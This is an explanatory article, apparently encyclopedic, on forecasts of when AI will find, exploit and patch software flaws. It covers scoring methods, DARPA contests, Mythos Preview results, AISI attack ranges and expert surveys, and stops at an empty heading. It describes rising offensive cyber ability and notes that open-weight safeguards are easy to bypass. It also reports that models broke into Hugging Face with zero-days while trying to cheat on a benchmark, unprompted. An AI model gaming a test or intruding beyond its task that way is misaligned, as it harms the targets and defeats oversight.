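# Forecasts of when AI will be able to secure software, and how accurate they have been

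## What is being forecast and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts about AI and software security are predictions of when AI systems will find, exploit, repair and prevent software flaws at least as well as skilled specialists. Researchers, forecasting websites, government institutes and AI companies have made them by surveying experts, extending trend lines, writing scenarios and setting project deadlines. The subject matters to anyone who depends on software, because attackers and defenders can both use the ability to find flaws. The dates of some predictions have now passed, but it is hard to compare those predictions with events because "securing software" covers several different jobs and forecasters rarely mean all of them.

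### The tasks

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do what its owner does not allow. An exploit is a working program or input that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a change to a program that removes a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed.

A forecast may concern any of six tasks. Three deal with flaws in existing code: finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit for it, and writing a patch. The other three aim to produce code without such flaws: writing secure new code, rewriting old code in a memory-safe language, and proving code correct by formal verification. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, have rules that prevent most errors in how programs use memory. Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification.

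A date forecast for one of these does not apply to another. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), treat finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as distinct tasks that need different skills, and AI progress on the two has been uneven. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. For *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with one grading rule so that different systems can be compared. On the resulting index, made up mostly of exploit-writing tests, the model was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI could not tell whether the model was also ahead of trend at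 finding flaws, because recorded vulnerabilities rose sharply after the release but so did spending on the search, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic's programme alone.

The gap between finding flaws and patching them is even wider. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 920 past vulnerabilities in 139 open-source projects. On an initial set of 615, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an acceptable patch in 82.3% of cases when given an input that triggered the flaw and the resulting crash log. When it had to find a flaw, trigger it and then patch it, it succeeded in 19.2% of cases. GPT-5.4, a later model from OpenAI, scored 87.1% on patching alone and 65.9% on the whole task, using the full set. The task sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but the patching score rose by about 5 percentage points between the two models, while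 the score for the whole task more than tripled.

In other tests, AI systems also scored much higher at patching flaws than at detecting them. *BountyBench* (2025) recorded patching rates of up to 90.6%, but six of its eight AI agents had unaided detection rates that could not be distinguished from zero. For smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on blockchains, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) cites a 90.2% patching score for GPT-5.2 when the model knew which mechanism was broken. The best detection score in the paper's own tests was 47.5%.

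How well AI patches software depends on what counts as "patched". *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. The best agent stopped the reported crash in 97.2% of tasks. The researchers then tried related inputs that exploit the same flaw, checked that the program still handled ordinary inputs properly, and ran the project's own tests. The agent's patches passed all of these checks in only 59.2% of tasks. In about half of the agent's failures that the researchers examined, it had added a check where the program crashed without fixing the cause elsewhere. The researchers chose flaws whose cause lies away from the crash, so 59.2% probably understates how agents do on everyday bugs. A forecast that AI would fix 90% of flaws like those in *PatchBench* by late 2026 is true if a fix only has to stop the reported crash, but false if it also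 has to pass the other checks.

### Why "the most effective security work" has no agreed measure

Instead of forecasting individual tasks, a forecaster could predict when AI will do the most effective security work. At least four kinds of work could count as the most effective, and they are not measured in a common unit.

One part of securing software is finding flaws before attackers do. The natural measure is the number of flaws found, but a rising number is ambiguous. Epoch AI found that severe vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations in May 2026 exceeded the 2025 baseline by 262%. That is good news if the flaws are then patched, but otherwise it means more known flaws that attackers could exploit. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery scores the highest impact of 20 emerging risks* describes a backlog of critical flaws that grows faster than defenders can clear it.

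Speed of repair is another possible measure, though writing the patch is only part of the delay, because users then have to install it. Shen and colleagues cite a figure from Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, that vendors took 52 days on average to fix a flaw in 2021. An AI system that wrote perfect patches in a minute would not shorten the time users take to install them.

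Removing whole classes of flaw avoids the race altogether. *Back to the Building Blocks*, a February 2024 report from the White House's cyber office, advocated this approach. ITPro's *US lawmakers are pushing for a shift to memory safe programming languages* quotes it as calling the programming language the "highest leverage" place to reduce memory errors. This kind of success is hard to count because it consists of vulnerabilities that were never written. A team that rewrote a risky library would add nothing to a tally of bugs found. Proving that a program meets its specification is the most demanding candidate, and the proof's value depends on how much of the program's behaviour the specification covers. According to Black's *Reliability in Building Blocks for Secure Software*, the White House report recommended formal methods alongside memory-safe languages and hardware.

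A forecaster who wants a question with a clear answer is likely to end up with one about attack skill, because the available tests offer little on defence. Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's index is explicitly about defence, and in it models write rules for detecting attacks rather than repair code. Epoch AI also found no benchmark for discovering flaws in source code that the best models had not already saturated, meaning that they scored too close to the maximum to be told apart.

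### The yardsticks

Three more terms recur in forecasts. A capture-the-flag task is a contained security puzzle that the solver completes by retrieving a hidden string from a vulnerable system. The string proves that the solver both found the flaw and used it, as Yan explains in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which researchers can test a multi-step attack. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Researchers derive it from tasks that take people different amounts of time.

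The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also grades tasks by the experience they normally require, from apprentice (under a year) to expert (ten years or more). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models "started completing expert-level tasks" in 2025, which is a much weaker claim than saying they can do an expert's job.

### Once, reliably, widely

A claim that AI "can" do a security task may mean that a model did it once, that a model does it reliably at an affordable price, or that many people can use such a model. Forecasts often don't distinguish between these thresholds, which may be reached months or years apart.

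Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, one of AISI's cyber ranges, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that every other model failed all ten. On this evidence, a forecast of when an AI would first complete the range can be resolved, but a forecast of when one would complete it with 80% reliability remains open.

Published scores can blur the difference between succeeding occasionally and succeeding reliably. OpenAI counts a hard capture-the-flag exercise as a success if any of 12 attempts works, and it allows 16 attempts for its cyber ranges. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten would, if the attempts were independent, succeed at least once in sixteen about 81% of the time. Whether such a score is misleading depends on the task. Running an exploit more or less shows whether it works, so an attacker can discard fifteen failures and use the one success. Patches have no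 such simple test, as Shen and colleagues showed, so somebody has to work out which of the sixteen is sound.

The spending limit matters as much as repetition. Shi and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 through the whole chain of finding, triggering and patching under different limits. It succeeded in 0.4% of tasks at $1 per task, 11.0% at $5, 19.2% at $10 and 34.1% with no limit. The later Opus 4.6 succeeded in 37.9% at $10 and 62.6% with no limit. The same model can therefore meet or miss a forecast depending on the budget, which the forecaster may not have specified.

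Wide availability is the threshold that matters most for harm, and Halstead and Righetti built their survey question around it. They define an elite exploit as one that spreads without user action, gives high privileges and works on widely used software. The threshold is met when access to leading AI models enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone for three months, to develop one. They judge that it has not been met, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards is public, but they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable version without safeguards would meet it.

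The lag between closed models and equivalent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, seems to be shrinking. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, recent open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, open models are also much cheaper to run and their safeguards are easy to bypass, so the thresholds of price and availability are reached closer together.

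### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a stated date. When the date passes, someone decides whether the event happened, using criteria fixed in advance. This decision is called the resolution. The forecast then gets a score based on the probability and the outcome.

A median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, though people often misread it as a prediction of the year in which it will happen. For the elite-exploit bar, the median expert in the GovAI survey gave 2031. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gave 2029. An expert whose median was 2031 might also have put a 15% chance on 2026, so an arrival in 2026 would be a surprise but would hardly refute the forecast. If a forecaster gives probabilities for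 a range of dates, a scorer can check how much probability the forecaster put on the correct date. With only a median, the scorer can measure the error in years, or collect many medians and check whether about half the events happened before their median dates.

Some forecasts predict a benchmark score for a given date. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes an early 2025 forecast by a team of researchers that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. It calls the forecast "largely on point". The error in such a forecast is the difference between the predicted and actual scores. This measure is less useful near the top of the scale, where a large gain in ability may raise the score by only a point or two.

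A doubling time is the time in which a fitted trend, such as the time horizon, doubles. It can be scored by extending the trend to a later date and comparing the result with what researchers then measure. Small changes in the estimate lead to large differences in the forecast over time. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI put the doubling time for cyber tasks at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the older figure implies growth by a factor of 2.8 and the newer one by almost 6. The February estimate assumed a token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write per task) of 2.5 million tokens, and a different budget could give a different trend.

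### Brier scores and calibration

For yes-or-no questions the commonest score is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that an AI system will pass a security test by the end of a year. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it passes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. Someone who says 50% gets 0.25 either way.

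The Brier score squares errors so that forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, gives a counterexample in its *Scores FAQ*. If forecasters were awarded the probability they gave to the correct outcome, someone who believed that a fair die had a 17% chance of landing on six would do better on average by claiming 5%. Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, which is also proper and is the natural logarithm of the probability placed on what actually happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gave 99% to the wrong answer scores −4.6, and one who gave 99.9% scores −6.9. Metaculus also averages scores over the life of a question, so a forecaster gains little by becoming certain the day before the answer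 arrives.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will occur. Calibration can only be assessed over a set of forecasts. A forecaster can be well calibrated but useless if they answer every question with the same long-run average.

If the true probability that the system passes the security test is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 from saying 50%. A forecaster who says 95% has the worst expected score of the three, about 0.27. But 70% of the time the system passes, and then the 95% forecaster scores 0.0025 and looks like the best. It takes about 80 independent questions of this kind before the 70% forecaster's expected lead over the 50% forecaster reaches two standard errors, a common minimum for ruling out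 luck. Metaculus therefore calls scores on individual questions "not very informative".

Questions about AI security are rarely independent. One strong model can settle a dozen of them in the same direction in the same month, so a forecaster who expected fast progress can be right a dozen times because of what was largely one good guess. For this reason, Metaculus sometimes changes the weight of closely correlated questions in its tournaments. *Scoring Rules* points out that when forecasters answer different questions, one of them may have had easier questions. A low average Brier score on forecasts of next month's benchmark results does not show that the same person or panel can predict when the first reliable AI patching system will arrive.

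## What AI systems have done in software security so far

Scoring forecasts about AI and software security requires a dated record of what happened. That record begins in 2016, when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held a hacking contest for machines, at a time when language models could not yet write useful code.

### DARPA's two contests

The Cyber Grand Challenge tested whether machines could find and patch flaws without human help. More than 100 teams entered, according to DARPA's *CGC*, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The organisers wrote new programs and hid flaws in them. Each team's machine had to find the flaws, install repaired programs that still worked, and find weaknesses in its opponents' programs. The final ran for 96 rounds and lasted a little over nine hours, based on the start and end times in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand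 Challenge*. Kerner (2016) reports in *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem* that the machines produced 421 replacement programs and that the three-year effort cost about $55 million.

Mayhem, the winning machine, played against some of the world's best human teams in that weekend's DEF CON capture-the-flag tournament. The organisers had switched to the format of the machine contest so that Mayhem could take part. Mike Walker, who managed the programme for DARPA, forecast beforehand that any finish "save last place would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem came last, though at times it was ahead of some human teams.

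DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025. It used real open-source software, and teams could build their systems around language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park et al., 2026) describes the final, in which seven systems worked for about 143 hours with no human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws in projects written in C and Java. Most were handmade imitations of past flaws, so that a model could not have memorised the answers. A system proved it had found a flaw by supplying an input that triggered it, for example by crashing the program. It did not have to write a full exploit. Patches earned up to 6 points and triggering inputs up to 2, with deductions for late or inaccurate submissions.

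In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to the agency's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% and patched 25%. DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws in the final, which put the results at 77% found and 61% patched, and later corrected the total to 63. A forecast that the finalists would find at least 80% would have looked wrong when DARPA announced the results, but correct after it revised the total.

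The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java projects and 6 in C. They supplied patches for 11 of these. All 11 were in Java, according to the closing slides by the programme manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*. Memory errors are common in C, so the lack of patches for the six C flaws is a notable gap in an otherwise strong result.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. This comparison makes the AI systems look too cheap, because a bounty pays for a whole flaw, while a "task" on Carney's slides is any one successful submission: a triggering input, a patch, a verdict on somebody else's bug report, or a bundle linking these. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about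 $8,300 for each planted flaw that they patched. The cost of one repair lies somewhere between $152 and $8,300, since the higher figure also covers duplicated work and the real flaws that the teams found.

It is also hard to tell how much of the result came from language models. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, which feeds a program many varied inputs and checks for crashes, on the parts of the software they knew to be vulnerable. It found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, or 34 of 63 in total. So it missed at least 20 of the 54 flaws that the contestants found. Claude Code, a general coding agent made by Anthropic, fixed 33 of the 63 flaws when the researchers gave it the inputs that triggered them.

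Several contest systems missed flaws that these basic methods caught, often because of engineering faults. The second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through the final, and another team lost most of its patching points because of a bug in its submission software. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied the basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three. The final therefore probably understates what the techniques of 2025 could do, and its 86% does not measure the contribution of AI alone.

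### The first real flaws

During the 2024 semifinal, a system built by Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, found an unplanted bug in SQLite, a very widely used database engine. Google's researchers then used their own agent, Big Sleep, to look for a more serious one there.

In October 2024, the AI agent Big Sleep found an exploitable memory error in SQLite (Google Project Zero, 2024). SQLite's developers fixed it the day they learned of it, before it reached an official release. The team behind Big Sleep believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. The researchers had given Big Sleep recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems, which they considered a better fit for the models of the time than an open-ended search.

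The researchers then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, but had not found it after 150 hours of processor time. They still thought that a fuzzer built specially for the target would probably do at least as well as Big Sleep. When scoring forecasts, October 2024 is therefore a good date for when an AI agent found a serious unknown flaw, but a poor one for when AI became better than existing tools at finding flaws.

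In July 2025 Google Cloud reported the first case of an AI agent helping to stop attackers from using a flaw they already knew about. The attackers were about to use a critical flaw in SQLite, and Google identified it in time by combining Big Sleep with intelligence about them. This is Google's own account, and it is unclear how far the agent would have got without the intelligence.

### What Claude Mythos Preview found

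Anthropic made much larger claims when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026), which introduced a programme giving partners access to the model, said that AI was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It reported thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a technical account of flaws the model found. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely. Another had been in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have tested very heavily, for 16 years, though Anthropic thought it would be hard to exploit. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and also produced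 several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

At the time of the announcement, outsiders could check little of this. Over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published digital fingerprints of some reports, which it could later match to the full documents. It also hired security contractors to review 198 reports. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%.

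The strongest outside confirmation came from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits other AI models, and says that only months earlier, open-source projects mostly knew AI-generated bug reports as "unwanted slop". Mozilla had seen no bug among the 271 that an elite human researcher could not have found. The result shows that AI can find many bugs quickly, but it doesn't support forecasts that AI will find flaws humans can't.

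Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox* counts 41 entries in Mozilla's security advisory for the release, three of which credit Claude directly. It attributes the difference between 41 and 271 to less serious bugs and general hardening, though a single entry can also cover several bugs. An earlier search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, led to 22 security fixes. The twelvefold increase from 22 to 271 measures the improvement between models only if the two searches were about equally thorough.

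### The dispute over discovery

This problem of unequal effort is central to the argument over whether Mythos Preview marked a big jump in skill at finding flaws. Epoch AI could not separate the model's skill from the surge in spending that accompanied it. Some of the evidence against a big jump comes from curl, a data-transfer tool whose code is among the most heavily audited in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

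AISLE, a security startup, says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. This is weaker evidence than the curl case, because recognising a flaw in a piece of code is easier than finding that piece of code in a large project. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, calls the belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models "just not true" and objects to Anthropic's refusal to release details.

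The security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that Mythos Preview and similar models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, perhaps comparable to an elite researcher, but that earlier models were already very good at it too. Its practical advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and rates the severity of flaws more accurately, which saves the people who check its reports a lot of time.

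In one of Anthropic's internal tests, Carlini and colleagues kept the amount of searching roughly constant by running three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects. They graded the resulting crashes from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model each produced perhaps 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers, if the published counts do not overlap. Mythos Preview produced 595, a little over twice as many. It also reached tier 5 on ten targets, while the older models reached it on none. These results suggest a moderate gain in finding flaws and a far larger one in exploiting them, though Anthropic was testing its own product, and equal numbers of runs need not mean equal spending.

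### The jump in writing exploits

The evidence on exploits is much clearer. Anthropic had given Opus 4.6 several hundred attempts to turn known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got partway in 29 more cases. Mozilla had already patched these flaws, so the test measured only exploit writing. Just a month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and a forecast that this would remain true of language models would have been wrong within weeks.

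*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic worried more about the model's ability to build complete attacks than about its ability to find flaws, and that the first ability was a main reason for restricting the model.

Some observers doubted that any jump had occurred, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests. Epoch AI attributed much of this disagreement to differences between two versions of Mythos Preview. An early version was close to GPT-5.5, but the version that partners received in April was considerably stronger. Several of the tests were also too easy by then to distinguish the two models. On Epoch AI's combined index (examined in a later section), GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead of trend, a much smaller lead than the April version's.

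### From reports to patches

Far fewer of the flaws found by AI have been patched than disclosed. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a mailing list on open-source security, copies the figures for 22 May 2026 from Anthropic's public tally of flaws found by its models. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of them (6%).

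By 2 November, the tally in Anthropic (2026) stood at 5,087 reports to maintainers and 629 patches, or 12%. The share patched had doubled since 22 May, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 970 of those 1,596 flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The true backlog may be smaller, because maintainers can fix a flaw without telling Anthropic, and the two tallies may not have been compiled in exactly the same way.

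Most of the reports seem to describe real flaws. External security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only a sixth of the 37,966 candidates. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers with a warning that they may contain false positives. A forecast of "flaws found by AI" could therefore resolve on the same day at about 38,000 if it counts candidates, 6,000 if it counts confirmed flaws, or 600 if it counts patched ones.

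### Attacks on simulated networks

Finding and exploiting a single flaw is only part of a real attack, which may involve dozens of steps across many machines. AISI built two cyber ranges to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, and "Cooling Tower" a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the attack's 32 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens. Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed an average of 9.8 with the same budget. Larger budgets improved results, and the best single run in the study reached step 22. AISI estimated in this study that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack, but in later posts it estimated about 20 hours. That difference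 would affect a forecast stated in expert hours, even though the models had not changed.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts, with a budget of 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could do before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

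It failed on Cooling Tower at first. AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first to complete Cooling Tower. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by late July two newer models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could complete The Last Ones consistently. On this one test, AI systems went from a first success to roughly reliable completion in three to four months.

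These networks are much easier targets than well-run real ones. They have no active defenders or defensive software, a model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and each attack begins with access to the network. For these reasons, AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. Epoch AI says the attack used at least three zero-days across OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, and that nobody had told the models to do it. A company's live systems are a more realistic target than a test range without defenders, but one incident isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

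Epoch AI says benchmark results and expert assessments had already led it to expect that models with their safeguards disabled could do something like this. That is plausible, since models had shown similar skills on the ranges. But Epoch AI said this after the event and cites no probability that anyone gave beforehand, so the claim can't be scored as a forecast.

### Who can use these abilities

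Access to the strongest models remains restricted. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded a programme that gives qualifying security professionals access to its most capable models, with fewer of the filters that block cyber requests. The programme places these professionals in three tiers according to their work. Most people, including most attackers, would have to use public models with safeguards or open-weight models.

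In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, based on two kinds of test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested, matched closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated company network, one of AISI's cyber ranges, it got only as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. Running GLM-5.2 on a range for 100 million tokens cost about $46, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6.

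Adding 4 to 7 months to April 2026 would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI cautions against this kind of inference because its estimate describes how open models caught up with the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026, and does not predict whether they will repeat the larger jump that followed. In late July, Epoch AI judged that open-weight models had not reached Mythos Preview's level.

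Public models could already change what beginners can do, but AI help made no statistically significant difference on the harder challenges in a test by the research organisation RAND. The test used capture-the-flag challenges and the chatbots of August 2025, and participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds. They had eight hours for the harder challenges and almost never solved them.

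In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to the version of Claude Code available in April 2026, running on Opus 4.6 and a smaller model. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and intervened only when a process got stuck.

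RAND's 2025 test measured how much a chatbot helped a person, while in the 2026 test its own researchers ran an agent that did the work by itself. The conclusion that a novice could now do the same assumes that novices can install and start the agent, which seems reasonable but which RAND did not test on people. In one case, a model also used progress that another model had already made on the target, which would make that result look quicker and cheaper than a fresh attempt. Even so, the change is large for eight months. Anyone who predicted from the 2025 result that AI would give beginners little help would have been right about chatbots but wrong about the agents that followed.

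### Milestones and thresholds

The table applies the three thresholds from the previous section: once, reliably and widely. A system can be widely available without being reliable, like the open-source entries from the AI Cyber Challenge.

| Milestone | First date shown | Who verified it | Threshold met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines find and patch flaws in purpose-built programs without human help | August 2016 | DARPA | Once |
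| An AI agent finds an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software | October 2024 | SQLite's developers, who fixed it | Once |
| AI systems find 86% and patch 68% of flaws planted in real projects | August 2025 | DARPA; Zhang and colleagues analysed the results | Once, by seven systems combined; widely available as open source, but not reliable |
| A model writes working exploits for many known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine | April 2026 | Anthropic only (Carlini and colleagues) | Once, many times over; reliability unclear and access restricted |
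| A model finds hundreds of flaws in one browser | April 2026 | Mozilla, which fixed them | Reliable on this evidence, at an unclear price; access restricted |
| Agents solve challenges that defeated novices with chatbots | April 2026 | RAND (Sperisen and colleagues) | Widely, for puzzles without defenders |
| A model completes a 32-step attack on an undefended simulated company network | April 2026 | AISI | Once in April (3 of 10 attempts); consistently by July; access restricted |
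| A model completes an attack on a simulated industrial control system | Spring 2026 | AISI | Once (3 of 10 attempts) |
| Models break into a live company using zero-days, without instructions to do so | July 2026 | OpenAI, as Epoch AI reports | Once |

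## Surveys that ask experts for dates

One way to forecast when AI will be able to secure software is to ask people who know the field. Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has asked thousands of AI researchers when machines will match people at various tasks. In 2025 GovAI began asking roughly 20 security experts and forecasters about one narrowly defined hacking ability. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, asked 111 people, most of them with experience in the US government, about both general AI and cyber risk. The larger surveys mostly concern AI in general, while GovAI put its more specific question to at most 21 people at a time.

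### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

AI Impacts has run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. According to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions in 2023 were the same as in the two earlier rounds. Changes in the answers across these three rounds therefore mostly reflect changes in opinion or in who answered.

Researchers can ask experts for the year by which an event reaches a given probability ("By what year is there a 50% chance that machines can do this?") or for the probability that it happens by a given year ("How likely is it that machines can do this by 2035?"). Each answer is one point on a graph of probability against time.

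Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents gave three points for a milestone, each pairing a year with a probability. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, which gives a probability for every year, and combine everyone's curves into one. The date people usually quote is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%.

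Both steps require judgement. A curve with two adjustable parameters can't usually pass through all three points, so analysts have to choose which points it will miss. Their choice makes little difference near the years the respondent considered, but it can make a large difference decades later.

The method of combining curves matters most when respondents disagree. Suppose three researchers give 50% dates of 2030, 2035 and 2100, so the median is 2035. An analyst could instead average their probabilities for each year. If they give 70%, 50% and 5% for 2035, the average is about 42%, so the combined curve reaches 50% some time after 2035. Both methods are valid, but they produce different "expert dates" from the same answers.

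### Dates that keep moving closer

The survey's best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the combined 50% dates from all four rounds, as given in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the latest results from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives 2060 instead of 2059 for the 2022 round.

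| Round | 50% date for HLMI | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date barely changed in the first six years. It then moved 12 or 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the 14 months to December 2024.

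If forecasters learn nothing except that another year has passed without the event, their median date should move later, because they can now rule out that year. The AI Impacts date instead moved earlier every time. Researchers in the earlier rounds seem to have underestimated how fast the field would move, and someone who expects the pattern to continue would consider 2042 too late. But there have been only three revisions, and the rounds did not survey exactly the same people. HLMI has also not arrived, so we can't yet tell whether the newer date is right.

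The HLMI date sets an outer limit for software security. Since "every task" includes finding flaws, patching them and proving code correct, a consistent respondent must expect AI to master each of them by that date. The limit is loose because HLMI requires machines to master even the hardest task, and they could master any particular security task much earlier.

### Tasks and occupations

When respondents in the December 2024 round were asked about jobs instead of tasks, their 50% date for being able to automate every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than their date for HLMI. The two dates should be close, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could not be automated. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers do not know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and in how they asked the questions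 may explain part of it.

One plausible reason for the gap is that "every task" suggests a list of technical problems, while "every occupation" brings to mind jobs that involve responsibility, trust and dealing with other people. If so, the same person would probably give an earlier date when asked "When will AI find vulnerabilities better than a skilled researcher?" than when asked "When could AI replace vulnerability researchers?" A forecast that "experts expect AI to do security work by 2035" is therefore hard to interpret without the exact question.

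### The coding milestones

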